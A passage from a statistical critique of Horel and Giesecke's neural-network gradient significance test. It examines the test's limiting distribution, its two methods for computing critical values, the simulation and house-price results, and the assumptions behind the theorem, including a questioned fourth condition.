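The first term is positive when h has the same sign as the error ε. The second is a penalty for moving away from the truth. Multiplying by rₙ gives 2h(X)ε − h(X)²/rₙ, whose second term shrinks as rₙ grows.

We next subtract the expected value, sum over the sample and divide by √n. By the central limit theorem, the result for any fixed h is approximately normal with mean zero and variance 4σ²E[h(X)²]. This variable, written G(h), is a score for how closely h happens to align with the errors in the sample. For two functions s and t, the covariance of G(s) and G(t) is 4σ²E[s(X)t(X)], so similar functions get similar scores. A collection of jointly normal variables like this, one for each function in a space, is called a Gaussian process.

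Theorem 1 in Horel and Giesecke states that

rₙ(fn − f0) ⇒ h*, where h* is the function in Θ with the highest score G(h).

The arrow ⇒ means that the distribution of the left side approaches that of the right side. Each new sample brings new errors and therefore new scores. The network's magnified error behaves like the permitted function that best matches those errors. The proof first uses the convergence rate to show that hₙ stays bounded in probability. It then applies a central limit theorem that holds for all the scores together, and finally a theorem under which the maximiser of a converging process converges to the maximiser of its limit.

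The theorem has four conditions:

1. The features have a joint density that is bounded and strictly positive throughout the box.
2. The loss function is squared error.
3. The number of hidden units grows slowly enough that Kₙ^(2+1/d) log Kₙ stays within a constant multiple of n.
4. The fitted network scores at least as high as every candidate f0 + h/rₙ with h in Θ, apart from a vanishing error, when the score is the centred reduction in squared error, summed over the sample and multiplied by rₙ/√n.

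Shen and colleagues call the theory difficult to apply and verify in practice. Whether a trained network meets the theory's conditions is a separate question from how the limit follows from them.

The average of the network's error over the sample has a simpler limit. Under their own conditions, Shen and colleagues prove that the sum of fn(xᵢ) − f0(xᵢ) over the sample, divided by √n, approaches a normal distribution with variance σ². This result requires the network to grow more slowly than convergence alone does. In one of their examples, the number of hidden units must stay below the order of n^(1/8)/(log n)². They checked the result by training networks on 200 simulated data sets at each of six sample sizes from 50 to 500, and normality tests found no departure from the predicted distribution. But positive and negative errors cancel in this sum, and it doesn't measure slopes. The gradient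 statistic depends on the shape of the error across the whole feature space, so Horel and Giesecke need a limit for the entire function.

### From the network to its squared gradient

The delta method is the standard way to derive the distribution of a function of an estimate from the distribution of the estimate itself. It approximates the function by a straight line near the true value. If the estimate has a small normal error, the error in a smooth function of it is approximately that error multiplied by the function's derivative.

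The first-order delta method gives no useful answer when the derivative is zero. Chen and Fang (2019), in *Inference on Functionals under First Order Degeneracy*, illustrate this with the square of a population mean. The derivative of θ² is 2θ, so if the true mean is zero, the first-order approximation to the error in the squared estimate is also zero. With 10,000 observations of variance 1, the sample mean is typically about 0.01 from zero, and its square is about 0.0001. Multiplying the square by √n = 100 gives 0.01, which shrinks to zero as n grows. Multiplying by n instead gives a number around 1, which has a χ²₁ distribution in the limit. The second-order delta method obtains this limit from the function's second derivative.

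Chen and Fang list several familiar tests with the same feature, including Wald tests and the Cramér–von Mises test of whether data follow a given distribution. All of them measure a squared distance from the null hypothesis, and a squared distance is flat at its minimum.

The mean squared derivative is another such distance. Write φ(f) for the average of (∂f/∂xⱼ)² under the weight measure μ. Moving from f0 a small distance t in the direction of a function h gives

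φ(f0 + th) = φ(f0) + 2t ∫ (∂f0/∂xⱼ)(∂h/∂xⱼ) dμ + t² ∫ (∂h/∂xⱼ)² dμ.

Under the zero-gradient null, ∂f0/∂xⱼ is zero wherever μ puts weight. The first two terms on the right therefore vanish and only the squared term remains. The fitted network corresponds to t = 1/rₙ and h = hₙ, so

rₙ² φ(fn) = ∫ (∂hₙ/∂xⱼ)² dμ.

This holds exactly at every sample size. Theorem 2 replaces hₙ by its limit:

rₙ² φ(fn) ⇒ ∫ (∂h*/∂xⱼ)² dμ.

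The magnified statistic behaves like the mean squared slope, along feature j, of the function that best matches the errors.

With population weights, φ(fn) averages the squared slopes over the whole population, whereas the gradient statistic averages them over the sample. Replacing the population average with the sample average does not change the limit (Proposition 3). Under the null, the squared slopes are of order 1/rₙ², and the error from averaging them over a finite sample is even smaller.

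In the simulation, rₙ² ≈ 122, so multiplying the gradient statistic of the pure-noise feature X₈, 4.20 × 10⁻⁶, by rₙ² gives about 0.0005. The scaled statistic is about 1.2 for X₇, the weakest relevant feature, and about 160 for X₁. Theorem 2 applies only to features for which the null is true. For a relevant feature, the unscaled statistic should approach a positive λⱼ as the sample grows, so the scaled statistic grows without limit, and a test that compares it with a fixed percentile of the null distribution will eventually reject.

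### The series form

Theorem 2 describes the limit through a maximisation over infinitely many functions, which is hard to compute directly. For population weights and a suitable set of basis functions, Theorem 4 rewrites the limit as a formula in chi-square variables.

With one feature spread evenly between −1 and 1, the building blocks can be the constant function and the waves √2·cos(kπx) and √2·sin(kπx) for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Write a function h as a sum of these blocks φᵢ with coefficients hᵢ. Differentiating a wave turns a cosine into a sine or a sine into a cosine, and multiplies its size by αᵢ = kπ. As long as the function and its slope match at the two ends of the interval, this gives

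mean squared derivative = Σᵢ αᵢ²hᵢ² and ‖h‖² = Σᵢ dᵢ²hᵢ²,

where dᵢ² = 1 + (kπ)² + (kπ)⁴ collects the contributions of the function, its slope and its second derivative. The constant function has αᵢ = 0 and dᵢ² = 1.

The score of h is also a sum, G(h) = Σᵢ hᵢξᵢ, where the ξᵢ are independent normal variables with variance 4σ². Each ξᵢ measures how closely one building block lines up with the errors. Finding h* therefore means making Σᵢ hᵢξᵢ as large as possible while keeping Σᵢ dᵢ²hᵢ² at or below B². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the solution:

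hᵢ = B · (ξᵢ/dᵢ²) / √(Σₘ ξₘ²/dₘ²).

Since a larger h gives a larger score, the maximiser always uses up the whole bound B. Substituting these coefficients into the mean squared derivative, and writing each ξᵢ² as 4σ² times a chi-square variable χᵢ², gives Theorem 4:

limit of rₙ² × (gradient statistic) = B² · [Σᵢ (αᵢ²/dᵢ⁴) χᵢ²] / [Σᵢ χᵢ²/dᵢ²].

The χᵢ² are independent, each with one degree of freedom, and the same draws appear in the numerator and denominator. For several features, the formula keeps this form but is built from products of waves. Horel and Giesecke derive it for independent uniform features.

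Higher frequencies now get smaller weights, whereas in the polynomial example higher powers got larger ones. Differentiation still amplifies the faster waves, through αᵢ², but the Sobolev norm penalises them much more heavily, through dᵢ⁴. In the one-feature case, the weight in the numerator is about 0.00084 for the waves with k = 1 and 0.000015 for those with k = 2, a drop by a factor of 55. The infinite sum therefore converges, and a modest number of terms approximates it well.

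The limit in Horel and Giesecke's formula is a ratio, although the abstract calls it a "mixture of chi-square distributions". The numerator is such a mixture, but the denominator is also random and depends on the same draws. A mixture of chi-squares has no upper limit, because any of its variables can be arbitrarily large. The ratio is B² times a weighted average of the numbers αᵢ²/dᵢ², with random weights χᵢ²/dᵢ², so it cannot exceed B² times the largest αᵢ²/dᵢ². In the one-feature case, the largest αᵢ²/dᵢ² is about 0.091.

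Half of the draws from the one-feature limit fall below about 0.0025B², and 5% exceed about 0.07B², which is close to the maximum. The constant function causes most of this spread. It has by far the largest weight in the denominator and adds nothing to the numerator, because a constant has no slope. In most samples, h* is therefore mainly a shift up or down. It consists mostly of waves only when the errors average almost exactly zero, and its mean squared slope is then near the maximum.

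The error variance cancels from the formula because the factor 4σ² appears in both the numerator and the denominator. In the two-coefficient example, by contrast, doubling σ² doubled the critical value. Horel and Giesecke call their test "pivotal", a term for a test whose null distribution does not depend on unknown quantities. But their limit still depends on B, the bound on the size and roughness of the function that the analyst is trying to estimate. Doubling B quadruples every percentile of the limit, so the analyst can't turn a gradient statistic into a p-value without a value for B.

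## Critical values and how the test performed

Horel and Giesecke compute critical values from their limit in two ways. The series method samples from the chi-square formula and needs an estimate of B. The discretization method replaces the Sobolev ball with a few hundred random networks and doesn't use B. On the same simulated data, a nominal 5% test rejected the null hypothesis for a pure-noise feature 35% of the time with the series method and never with discretization.

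### Sampling from the series

The formula in Theorem 4 has infinitely many terms, so Horel and Giesecke keep only the waves with frequencies 0 to 3 along each feature, a truncation order of N = 4. They draw an independent chi-square value for each wave they keep and insert the values into the formula's numerator and denominator, which gives one draw from the approximate null distribution. They make 10,000 draws this way with B set to 1 and find the value that 5% of them exceed.

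Even this short series has many terms when there are several features. Each feature contributes a constant, three cosines and three sines, so eight features give 7⁸, or about 5.8 million, products of these functions. With 68 features there would be about 3 × 10⁵⁷.

The draws still need a value of B. It must be large enough for the Sobolev ball to contain f0, but a larger B raises the critical value and reduces power, so Horel and Giesecke regard the norm of f0 itself as the best choice. To avoid estimating that norm directly, they add several columns of uniform random numbers to the data and train the network on the real and artificial features together. The null hypothesis is true for the artificial features, so their gradient statistics should follow the limit, including the factor that depends on B. The average of these statistics, divided by the average of the draws with B = 1, estimates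 that factor. An average over a few noise columns is unreliable, so they use the largest of the noise statistics instead, which also makes it more likely that the bound is large enough. The critical value is then

(largest noise statistic) × (95% point of the draws) / (mean of the draws).

The limit describes the gradient statistic multiplied by rₙ², but neither rₙ² nor B appears in this expression because the noise statistics absorb both. The theory contributes only the ratio of the 95% point to the mean, which is about 1.6 for eight independent uniform features. In effect, the series method checks whether a feature's score is more than about 1.6 times the highest score among a few columns of random numbers.

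### Random networks in place of the function space

The discretization method starts from Theorem 1, in which the limit h* is the function in the Sobolev ball with the highest random score G(h). No computer can search the whole ball, so Horel and Giesecke search a sample of it:

1. Generate 500 networks with the same architecture as the fitted one and random weights, and leave them untrained.
2. Draw a normal random score for each network, with a variance equal to the average of its squared output over the data.
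3. Pick the network with the highest score and compute its mean squared derivative along feature j. This is one draw from the approximate null distribution.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 10,000 draws, and take their 95% point as the critical value.

Since every draw comes from one of the same 500 networks, the 10,000 draws contain at most 500 different values.

Step 2 also simplifies the theory, in which similar functions get similar scores. Horel and Giesecke use a diagonal covariance matrix, which makes the 500 scores independent even though random sigmoid networks resemble one another. With small weights, each hidden unit outputs roughly one half whatever the input, so most of a network's output is a constant. The scores should therefore move almost in proportion to these constants, and the networks with the most extreme constants should have the highest score in nearly every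 draw. When the scores are independent, many more networks can score highest. Fallahgoul, Franstianto and Lin (2020), in *Asset Pricing with Neural Networks*, adapted the method to deeper networks and estimated the full covariance matrix instead.

### Results on simulated data

Horel and Giesecke tested both methods on the eight-feature function described earlier, in which X₈ does not affect the outcome. They generated 250 data sets. The training sets had 100,000 samples, and a network with 25 hidden units gave the lowest validation error. Its mean squared error on new data was 0.00031, compared with 0.35 for a linear regression. The table shows the share of data sets in which each test rejected the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

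| Feature | Series method | Discretization method | Linear t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 0.07 |
| X₂ | 1 | 1 | 0.07 |
| X₃ | 1 | 1 | 0.06 |
| X₄ | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| X₅ | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| X₆ | 1 | 1 | 0.07 |
| X₇ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₈ (no influence) | 0.35 | 0 | 0.04 |

Both versions of the gradient test had a power of 1 for all seven real features, whereas the t-test, which measures only linear trends, detected only X₇. In a regression from Horel and Giesecke's 2018 slides, the t ratio was 30 for X₇ and at most 1.6 in magnitude for every other feature.

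For X₈, the series method rejected in 35% of data sets, seven times as often as a 5% test should. The 2018 slides gave a rejection rate of 13%, and the text of a 2019 draft repeated that figure although the draft's table showed 35%. Both rates are far too high, since a test with a true rate of 5% would typically reject in 3.6% to 6.4% of 250 data sets. Horel and Giesecke suggest that the approximate limit may understate how much the statistic varies in finite samples.

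The discretization method never rejected the null hypothesis for X₈, and Horel and Giesecke describe its power and size as "perfect". A test may reject less often than its level allows and still be valid, so a rate of zero is much less harmful than the other method's 35%. But a calibrated 5% test would reject in about 12 or 13 of the 250 data sets, and its chance of never rejecting would be around three in a million. The 95% point of the random networks is evidently not the 95% point of X₈'s statistic, so a p-value computed from the same draws would not reliably measure how often chance produces a score that high. The two methods are supposed to approximate the same distribution, so with rejection rates of 35% and zero they can't both be accurate.

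Horel and Giesecke also tried correlated features, with a correlation of 0.5 between X₂ and X₃ and between X₅ and X₆. The test then rejected the null hypothesis for X₈ at a rate of 0.004, or one data set in 250. In their 2019 draft, the correlation changed the gradient statistic by less than 1% for most features and by almost 60% for X₅ and X₆. Most of that increase is real, because exp(X₅X₆) is steeper on average when the two features tend to have the same sign. The leave-one-out scores rose by 95% to 2,098%, which they took as a sign that the gradient statistic is more robust. But the score of X₁ rose to about 0.8, more than the outcome's total variance, and the largest jump was for X₄, which was not correlated with anything. Correlation can't explain these jumps. The retrained networks probably fitted badly, and if so, the comparison shows little about either measure.

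### How easy the simulation was

The errors in this simulation had a standard deviation of 0.01, so f0 accounts for about 99.97% of the variance of the outcome. Even X₇, the weakest real feature, is easy to detect. With the rest of the formula known, a regression would estimate X₇'s slope of 0.1 with a standard error of about 0.00005, so the slope is about 1,800 standard errors from zero.

The gradient statistics show the same separation, with X₇'s score about 2,400 times X₈'s. Any threshold in this gap, even a guess, would have sorted the eight features correctly. A power of 1 is therefore almost no evidence of how the test would perform on effects only a few standard errors from zero, where researchers most need a test.

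Good power is less certain on harder data. *Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks* (Mandel and Barnett, 2023) also tests features through a network's derivatives but obtains the null distribution by retraining on permuted data. In one simulation with only 500 samples, the errors varied more than any single wave-shaped effect in the formula. The paper's test for non-linearity detected a sine-shaped effect in 86% of the data sets and an effect proportional to the absolute value of a feature in 94%.

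### What sets the thresholds

Horel and Giesecke's rejection rule compares the gradient statistic itself with the 95% point of the limiting distribution, although their theorems are about rₙ² times the statistic. Omitting rₙ² does no harm in the series method, because the noise columns compensate for it, as they do for a much larger discrepancy.

If Horel and Giesecke had used the constants that the theory prescribes, their test would have declared the noise feature X₈ significant. The Sobolev norm of the simulated f₀ is about 25, and with eight features the 95% point of the limit is about 6 × 10⁻⁹ times B². Setting B = 25 and dividing by rₙ² ≈ 122 gives a threshold of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ for the gradient statistic. The reported score of X₈, 4.2 × 10⁻⁶, is more than a hundred times as high. Without the division by rₙ², the threshold would have been about 4 × 10⁻⁶, almost exactly X₈'s score. Using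 the noise columns avoids this problem because their scores show directly how large an irrelevant feature's score tends to be in a trained network.

A size of 0.35 is surprisingly high given that safeguard. X₈ is itself a column of uniform random numbers, so in a network with m similar noise columns it should have the highest score with probability 1/(m + 1), which is at most one third with two or more noise columns. The threshold is above the highest noise score, so X₈ should exceed it even less often. One possible explanation is that Horel and Giesecke estimated the factor once and reused it for all 250 data sets, so an unusually low estimate would have affected every test.

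For the discretization method, the scale of the random weights determines the threshold. Horel and Giesecke draw these weights from the Glorot distribution, a common choice for starting weights. It is a truncated normal distribution whose standard deviation is √(2/(in + out)), where "in" and "out" are the numbers of units on either side of the layer. With eight inputs and 25 hidden units, the standard deviation is about 0.25 in the hidden layer and 0.28 in the output layer. The mean squared slope of such a network along any one feature averages about 0.007, and its 95th percentile is roughly 0.026.

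These numbers indicate that the calculation included the scaling by rₙ², although the printed rule omits it. X₇'s unscaled score of 0.0101 is below 0.026, so an unscaled test would usually have missed X₇. Dividing 0.026 by rₙ² gives a threshold of about 0.0002. This is about fifty times X₈'s score and one fiftieth of X₇'s, which explains both the power of 1 and the size of 0.

This threshold has little to do with the null hypothesis. It doesn't depend on B, the bound on f0, and the procedure doesn't check whether the random networks fill the Sobolev ball or even belong to it. Instead, the threshold depends on the scale of the random weights, which follows a convention that programmers adopted to make training stable. Multiplying all the random weights by four would raise the threshold above X₇'s score, and dividing them by four would lower it below X₈'s, with no change to the fitted network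 or the data.

### More noise, same threshold

The random-network threshold also does not account for the size of the errors. Fallahgoul and colleagues note that multiplying every score by the same constant does not change which one is highest, so the factor 4σ² in the covariance can be dropped. This agrees with the limit theorem, where σ² cancels. But a trained network's gradient with respect to an irrelevant feature comes partly from fitting the errors, so in a finite sample it tends to be larger when the errors are larger. The same threshold can therefore be above the noise in one data set and within it in another.

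Fallahgoul and colleagues tested the method on simulated stock returns whose predictable part made up only about a tenth of the variance. They used up to 200 features, many of them strongly correlated, and up to 12,000 training observations, and repeated the experiment 100 times. With 500 random one-layer networks and a nominal level of 5%, the test found the features that mattered in 69% to 82% of repetitions. It also rejected the null hypothesis for the other features in 12% to 20% of repetitions. At the 1% level, the rate for those features was still as high as 13%.

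The errors in the simulation also depended on some of the features, which the theory does not allow, and this may have caused part of the excess. Fallahgoul and colleagues expect the test to perform better with independent errors. When they averaged the statistics over all 100 repetitions, the test cleanly separated the relevant features from the irrelevant ones, but an analyst with real data has only one repetition.

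Their version of the test includes the scaling factor in the rejection rule. This factor comes from an upper bound on the network's error, and the bound contains an unspecified constant. The theory also permits a range of exponents for the bound's approximation-error term. Two analysts could therefore follow the same theorem, scale the same gradient statistic differently and reach opposite conclusions.

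### House prices in Merced County

Horel and Giesecke applied the discretization method to 76,247 house sales in Merced County, California, between 1970 and 2017. They predicted the logarithm of the sale price from 68 features describing the house, its mortgage and taxes, foreclosures in the area, interest rates and the wider economy. Every variable was scaled to unit variance. They trained on 70% of the sales and chose a network with 150 hidden units, which had a mean squared error of 0.45 on the test data.

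At the 5% level, 64 of the 68 features were significant. The previous sale price had the highest score (1.640), followed by the area of the land (1.615), the month of sale (1.340) and the annual tax (0.383). The floor area of the house was tenth, at 0.057, lower than Horel and Giesecke expected. The four features that were not significant all measured median price changes, with scores from 0.000014 to 0.000044.

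The threshold can again be reconstructed from the random weights. For untrained networks with 68 inputs and 150 hidden units, the 95% point of the mean squared slope is roughly 0.003. With about 53,000 training sales, rₙ² is about 72, so the threshold for the gradient statistic is about 0.00005. This threshold is just above the highest of the four insignificant scores, which again suggests that the calculation included the scaling.

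Such a threshold is low for data this noisy. If a column of random numbers with unit variance were added to an ordinary linear regression with the same number of sales and an error variance of 0.45, its squared coefficient would average about 0.000008 and would exceed 0.00003 in one sample out of twenty. A network with 150 hidden units can fit errors in many more ways than a linear regression can. Its penalty on large weights partly counteracts this, but a column of random numbers could plausibly score above 0.00005. Horel and Giesecke did not report scores for any random columns in this application, and nobody knows which of the 68 features are truly irrelevant, so the study can't show the test's error rate.

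Several features also fail the conditions that give the null hypothesis a clear meaning. The data include the assessed values of the land and the buildings, and their total. Each can be computed from the other two, so the population does not determine separate slopes for them. The month of sale takes only twelve values, and its score depends on how steeply the network's output changes between months. Horel and Giesecke reasonably attribute its high rank to the spring selling season, but the score does not measure how much less accurate the predictions would be without the month.

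The ranking changed considerably between versions of the model. In the 2018 slides, Horel and Giesecke used 11 features and 50 hidden units for the same county. The month of sale ranked first with a score of 2.660, and the number of past sales ranked third with 0.705. In the larger model, the number of past sales dropped out of the top ten, so its score was below 0.057. Some change is legitimate, because each slope holds the other features fixed and the larger model has more of them. Someone valuing houses can use the high scores to see which features this network responds to. The label "significant" adds little, because it applies to 94% of the features and the threshold depends on the starting weights of untrained networks.

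## Whether the assumptions behind the limit hold

In the simulation, the series method rejected a true null hypothesis 35% of the time and the discretization method never did. The approximations in each method explain some of this error, but a more accurate calculation would help only if the limiting distribution describes trained networks. Horel and Giesecke derive that distribution from assumptions about the data, the smoothness of f0 and the training of the network. Several of these assumptions are routine in statistics and do little harm when slightly wrong. The fourth condition of Theorem 1 is a bigger problem, because an accurate least-squares fit does not satisfy it.

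### Independent samples and errors

Horel and Giesecke assume n independent draws from one population. With independent draws, the errors average out, and the score of each candidate function h has variance 4σ²E[h(X)²]. If the errors of related samples are positively correlated, the scores vary more than this, and irrelevant features get steeper slopes by chance.

House sales are related in this way. Several of the Merced County features, such as the number of foreclosures, describe the whole area in a given month, so each has at most 576 distinct values across the 76,247 sales between 1970 and 2017. Suppose 5% of the error variance came from shocks common to all sales in a month, and every month had the same number of sales. In a linear regression, the estimated slope of a monthly feature would then have more than seven times the variance that the usual formula gives. Chen and Shen derived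 their convergence rate for weakly dependent time series, so the network may still converge at the stated rate. But the variance of the scores would need extra terms for every pair of related errors.

The errors must also be independent of the features. In general, the covariance of the scores of two functions s and t is 4E[ε²s(X)t(X)]. If the error variance is the same everywhere, it factors out of the expectation as σ², which later cancels. If it changes with the features, the scores of the different waves in Theorem 4 become correlated and have unequal variances, so the series no longer consists of independent, identically distributed chi-square variables. An analyst can check for this by regressing the squared residuals on the features, and could in principle correct for it by estimating how the error variance changes and simulating scores with the right covariance.

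A yes/no outcome generally violates the assumption of constant error variance, so there is no need to test for it. Its variance is f0(x)(1 − f0(x)), so a lender predicting defaults could satisfy the assumption only if every applicant had the same probability of default, or if that probability took just two values that add up to one. Fallahgoul relaxes several of Horel and Giesecke's conditions but keeps this one.

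Fallahgoul and colleagues also assume that the errors are bounded, and argue that dividing the outcome by a large constant achieves this. Dividing by a constant shrinks an existing bound but can't create one, so this works only for outcomes that are already bounded.

### A positive density

The features must have a bounded, strictly positive density throughout a box. This assumption gives the null hypothesis a clear meaning. The proof also needs data everywhere to turn a bound on a function's average size into a bound on its largest value, because the average error can be small even when errors are large in regions where data almost never occur. According to the lemma that Horel and Giesecke use, the largest value is at most a constant times the average size raised to the power 2/(d + 2), where d is the number of features. With eight features, the power is 0.2, so an average size of 0.01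 gives a bound of about 0.4 times the constant. With 68 features, the same average size gives about 0.88 times the constant, and the bound hardly improves as the average shrinks.

The assumption that the features have a joint density is easy to check, and the house-price data violate it. The numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms, storeys and past sales are all counts. Total assessed value is the sum of two other features. The data also include the ratio of foreclosures to loans along with both of those numbers, and the spread between two mortgage rates along with the rates themselves. More than a dozen features are mortgage rates and fees at the time of the previous sale, so they all depend on a single date. The data therefore lie on a lower-dimensional set inside the 68-dimensional box and have no density there, which puts Horel and Giesecke's own application outside the scope of their theorem.

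Fallahgoul and colleagues defend the use of continuous features as typical for this kind of analysis. They argue that a feature with only a few values does not slow convergence, because the analyst can work with averages for each value, and that it may be more accurate to treat a feature with many values as continuous. This reasonably defends the network's predictions, but averages at two or three separate points do not determine a slope between them. *A Sieve Quasi-likelihood Ratio Test for Neural Networks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), which develops a competing test, lists the need for continuous features as a limitation of its own method.

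### Smoothness that increases with the number of features

The Sobolev norm involves derivatives up to order s = ⌊d/2⌋ + 2. That order comes from the central limit theorem for all the scores together, which holds only if the Sobolev ball is not too varied. The number of functions needed to have one within a distance δ of every member of the ball grows roughly like

exp((1/δ)^(d/s)).

The proof requires d/s to be less than 2, so s must exceed d/2. The next whole number above d/2 would be enough for the functions themselves. The second extra order ensures that their slopes, which have one fewer derivative, also meet this requirement.

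The smoothness assumption requires six derivatives for eight features, and 36 for the 68 features in the house-price data. No finite sample can confirm that a function has 36 derivatives, or even one. A very smooth function can come as close to a kinked one as we like, so a kink alone is not a serious problem, but the smooth version has a large norm. Rounding off a corner over a width of 0.1 produces sixth derivatives of around 100,000. The assumption therefore matters mostly because it limits the norm to B.

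Fallahgoul and colleagues, who use the same order, say that their assumptions fit the linear factor models common in finance. Linear functions have derivatives of every order, but an analyst who believed that f0 was linear would use a t-test. In a later paper, Fallahgoul calls the older conditions restrictive and requires only s > d/2, without classical derivatives. This lowers the smallest whole-number order from six to five for eight features and from 36 to 35 for 68 features.

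### Limits on the weights

Horel and Giesecke also assume that the networks' weights stay within the same bounds as n grows. An analyst can't check this on one trained network, because any single network satisfies such bounds for some choice of the constants.

Shen and colleagues use the same kind of limits, which they call V for the output weights and M for the input weights. They prove that every partial derivative of order m of such a network is at most

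V · Mᵐ · m!

in size, however many hidden units it has. This helps them control slopes, but it also has an awkward consequence. Any function that networks with fixed V and M can approximate arbitrarily well must obey the same bound. A function that obeys it for every m is analytic, which means that its values on a short interval determine it everywhere. Now suppose that price does not depend on floor area below 100 square metres and rises smoothly above that. An analytic function that is flat on an interval is flat everywhere, so networks with fixed weight limits can't come arbitrarily close to this price function. The sieve argument requires them to approximate every function in the Sobolev ball.

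Horel and Giesecke cite a 1989 theorem by George Cybenko for this approximation property, but the theorem places no limit on the weights. One remedy is to let the weight limits increase with n. Fallahgoul instead removes the limits and measures the variety of the family differently. Either change fits ordinary training, which rarely enforces a hard limit on the weights.

The number of hidden units K must also grow slowly enough that K^(2+1/d) log K stays within a constant multiple of the sample size n. This expression was about 3,000 in the simulation, which used 100,000 samples, and about 121,000 in the house-price application, which used 150 hidden units and about 53,000 training sales. Neither number violates the condition, because the constant is unspecified. In both cases Horel and Giesecke chose the network size by validation error, not by a formula in n.

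### Training close to the optimum

The theory describes a network that fits the data almost as well as any network in its family. Horel and Giesecke require the gap between the network's average loss and the best possible loss to vanish as n grows. Their convergence rate needs a stronger condition. A network whose average squared error exceeds the best by η is typically about √η away from the best network, so for an overall error of order 1/rₙ, η must shrink at least as fast as 1/rₙ². Shen and colleagues set a much stricter condition for their own test, that the gap become negligible compared with 1/n.

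Nobody can verify either requirement for a realistic network, because the loss can have many local minima and the best value is unknown. Horel and Giesecke trained with Adam, which adjusts the weights in small steps using a few samples at a time. In the simulation, they stopped when the validation error had not improved by more than 0.00001 for five passes through the data. For house prices, they used a threshold of 0.001 over ten passes and added a penalty on large weights, which changes the optimum. Both rules stop training when progress is slow, which can happen far from the optimum.

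In the simulation, the network's mean squared error on new data was 0.00031. Random errors in the data account for 0.0001 of that, and the remaining 0.00021 is the mean squared distance between fn and f0. The network had 251 weights. In an ordinary regression with 251 correctly specified coefficients, fitting the noise would contribute only about 0.00000025, some 800 times less. Almost all of the distance between fn and f0 must therefore have come from incomplete training or from having too few hidden units. The limiting distribution describes neither, since it models only how random errors in the sample affect the network.

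Braun, Kohler and colleagues partly justify ordinary training. They study networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent from starting weights drawn from suitable uniform distributions. They prove that if the Fourier transform of f0 decays fast enough, the L2 error, which measures average distance from f0, shrinks at the rate 1/√n up to a logarithmic factor. This shows that a network can predict well, without assuming that training found the best weights. But a bound on average distance does not give the distribution needed for a p-value, and it does not cover slopes.

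Mandel and Barnett's permutation test also requires well-fitted networks, and they warn that the derivatives of a badly trained network may not represent the real relationships. But they retrain on permuted data with the same procedure, so their null distribution includes some of the effects of imperfect training. Horel and Giesecke's limit does not account for these effects.

### The fourth condition

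Drafts of Horel and Giesecke's paper from February 2019 and March 2020 state Theorem 1 with three conditions, which concern the density, the loss function and the number of hidden units. A November 2020 version adds a fourth. In that version's acknowledgments, Horel and Giesecke credit Yerso Checya and Stefan Weber with finding gaps in the proofs of Theorem 1 and Proposition 3 and helping to repair them. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the paper in July 2020, and its page for the paper lists no correction. Readers who rely on Theorem 1 may want to check whether their copy has three conditions or four.

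The problem with Proposition 3 may have been minor. The 2019 proof contains the false claim that rₙ grows more slowly than n^(1/4), when the exponent in rₙ is above 1/4 for any number of features. The mistake affects a term that also contains the network's squared slopes. If Theorem 2 is right, these slopes are of order 1/rₙ² under the null hypothesis, so the term vanishes anyway.

The gap in Theorem 1 is harder to close. The 2020 version handles it by assuming Condition 4 about the fitted network, without deriving the condition from how the network is trained. There appears to be no published discussion of this condition, so the two objections below are based on a reading of the paper's formulas and are not established criticisms.

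Moving from f0 to a candidate f0 + h/rₙ brings a gain when h lines up with the errors and a penalty for the distance from f0. If we add up both effects over the sample and multiply by rₙ/√n, as Condition 4 does, the result is

(1/√n) Σᵢ 2h(Xᵢ)εᵢ − (√n/rₙ) · (1/n) Σᵢ h(Xᵢ)².

The first part is the noise term, which approaches the normal score G(h). The second is a penalty whose multiplier, √n/rₙ, grows without bound. At n = 100,000 with eight features, the multiplier is 316/11, or about 29. For a single observation, the penalty is small compared with the noise. But the sum of the noise terms grows only like √n, because they have both signs and partly cancel, while the sum of the penalties grows like n, because they are all positive.

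Condition 4 centres this expression by subtracting its expected value. This does not change the noise term, which has an expected value of zero, but it removes almost all of the penalty, which is nearly equal to its expected value. The network that satisfies Condition 4 therefore comes close to maximising the noise term alone over the whole Sobolev ball, whereas least squares maximises the noise term minus a large penalty.

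### What the missing penalty does

The difference is easiest to see for candidates that shift f0 up or down by a constant. With the penalty, the best shift is the average error in the sample, which is typically σ/√n, or about 0.00003, in the simulation. Without the penalty, a larger shift in the right direction always scores higher, so the best shift is as large as the Sobolev ball allows, even if the average error is tiny.

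The same happens for every other function. The score G(h) doubles when h doubles, so the maximiser is always on the edge of the ball. This is why B sets the scale of the limit in Theorem 4 and why the error variance σ² cancels. With smaller errors, all the scores shrink in proportion, but the maximiser is still on the edge. In the two-coefficient example, by contrast, the penalty was present and the spurious slopes were proportional to the size of the errors.

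For most samples with eight features, h* is close to a constant of size B. The norm of the simulated f0 is about 25, so B must be at least that large. Theorem 1 then implies that the fitted network will be too high or too low by about 25/11 ≈ 2.3 almost everywhere, which is nearly four times the standard deviation of the outcome. The network fitted in the simulation had a root mean squared prediction error of 0.018, so it evidently did not satisfy Condition 4, and an analyst would not want a network that satisfied it.

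More data would not help, because the multiplier on the missing penalty keeps growing. If one derived a limit that keeps the penalty, least squares would make errors of order 1/√n along any single fixed direction, such as a constant shift or one particular wave. These errors vanish when multiplied by only rₙ. The slower overall rate comes from adding up many such errors as the network grows, together with its approximation error. The null distribution of the gradient statistic would depend on how many directions the network can fit, how steep they are and how large σ² is, as it did for the polynomials. Of these, Theorem 4 includes only the steepness of the waves.

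Fallahgoul and colleagues build their result for deeper networks on Horel and Giesecke's proof of Theorem 1, so the same question arises for their test.

### From functions to slopes

The other objection concerns Theorem 2 and would remain even if Theorem 1 were secure. Theorem 1 measures the distance between two functions by the mean squared difference in their values. But the gradient statistic depends on their slopes, which can be very different even when their values are nearly equal.

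Suppose, for example, that the fitted network differs from f0 by a ripple in an irrelevant feature x,

fn(x) − f0(x) = sin(kπx) / (k·rₙ),

where the frequency k increases with n. Multiplied by rₙ, this error becomes sin(kπx)/k, which shrinks to zero. Its slope is π·cos(kπx), whose mean square stays near 4.9 for every k. The rescaled functions converge to zero, but the rescaled gradient statistic converges to 4.9.

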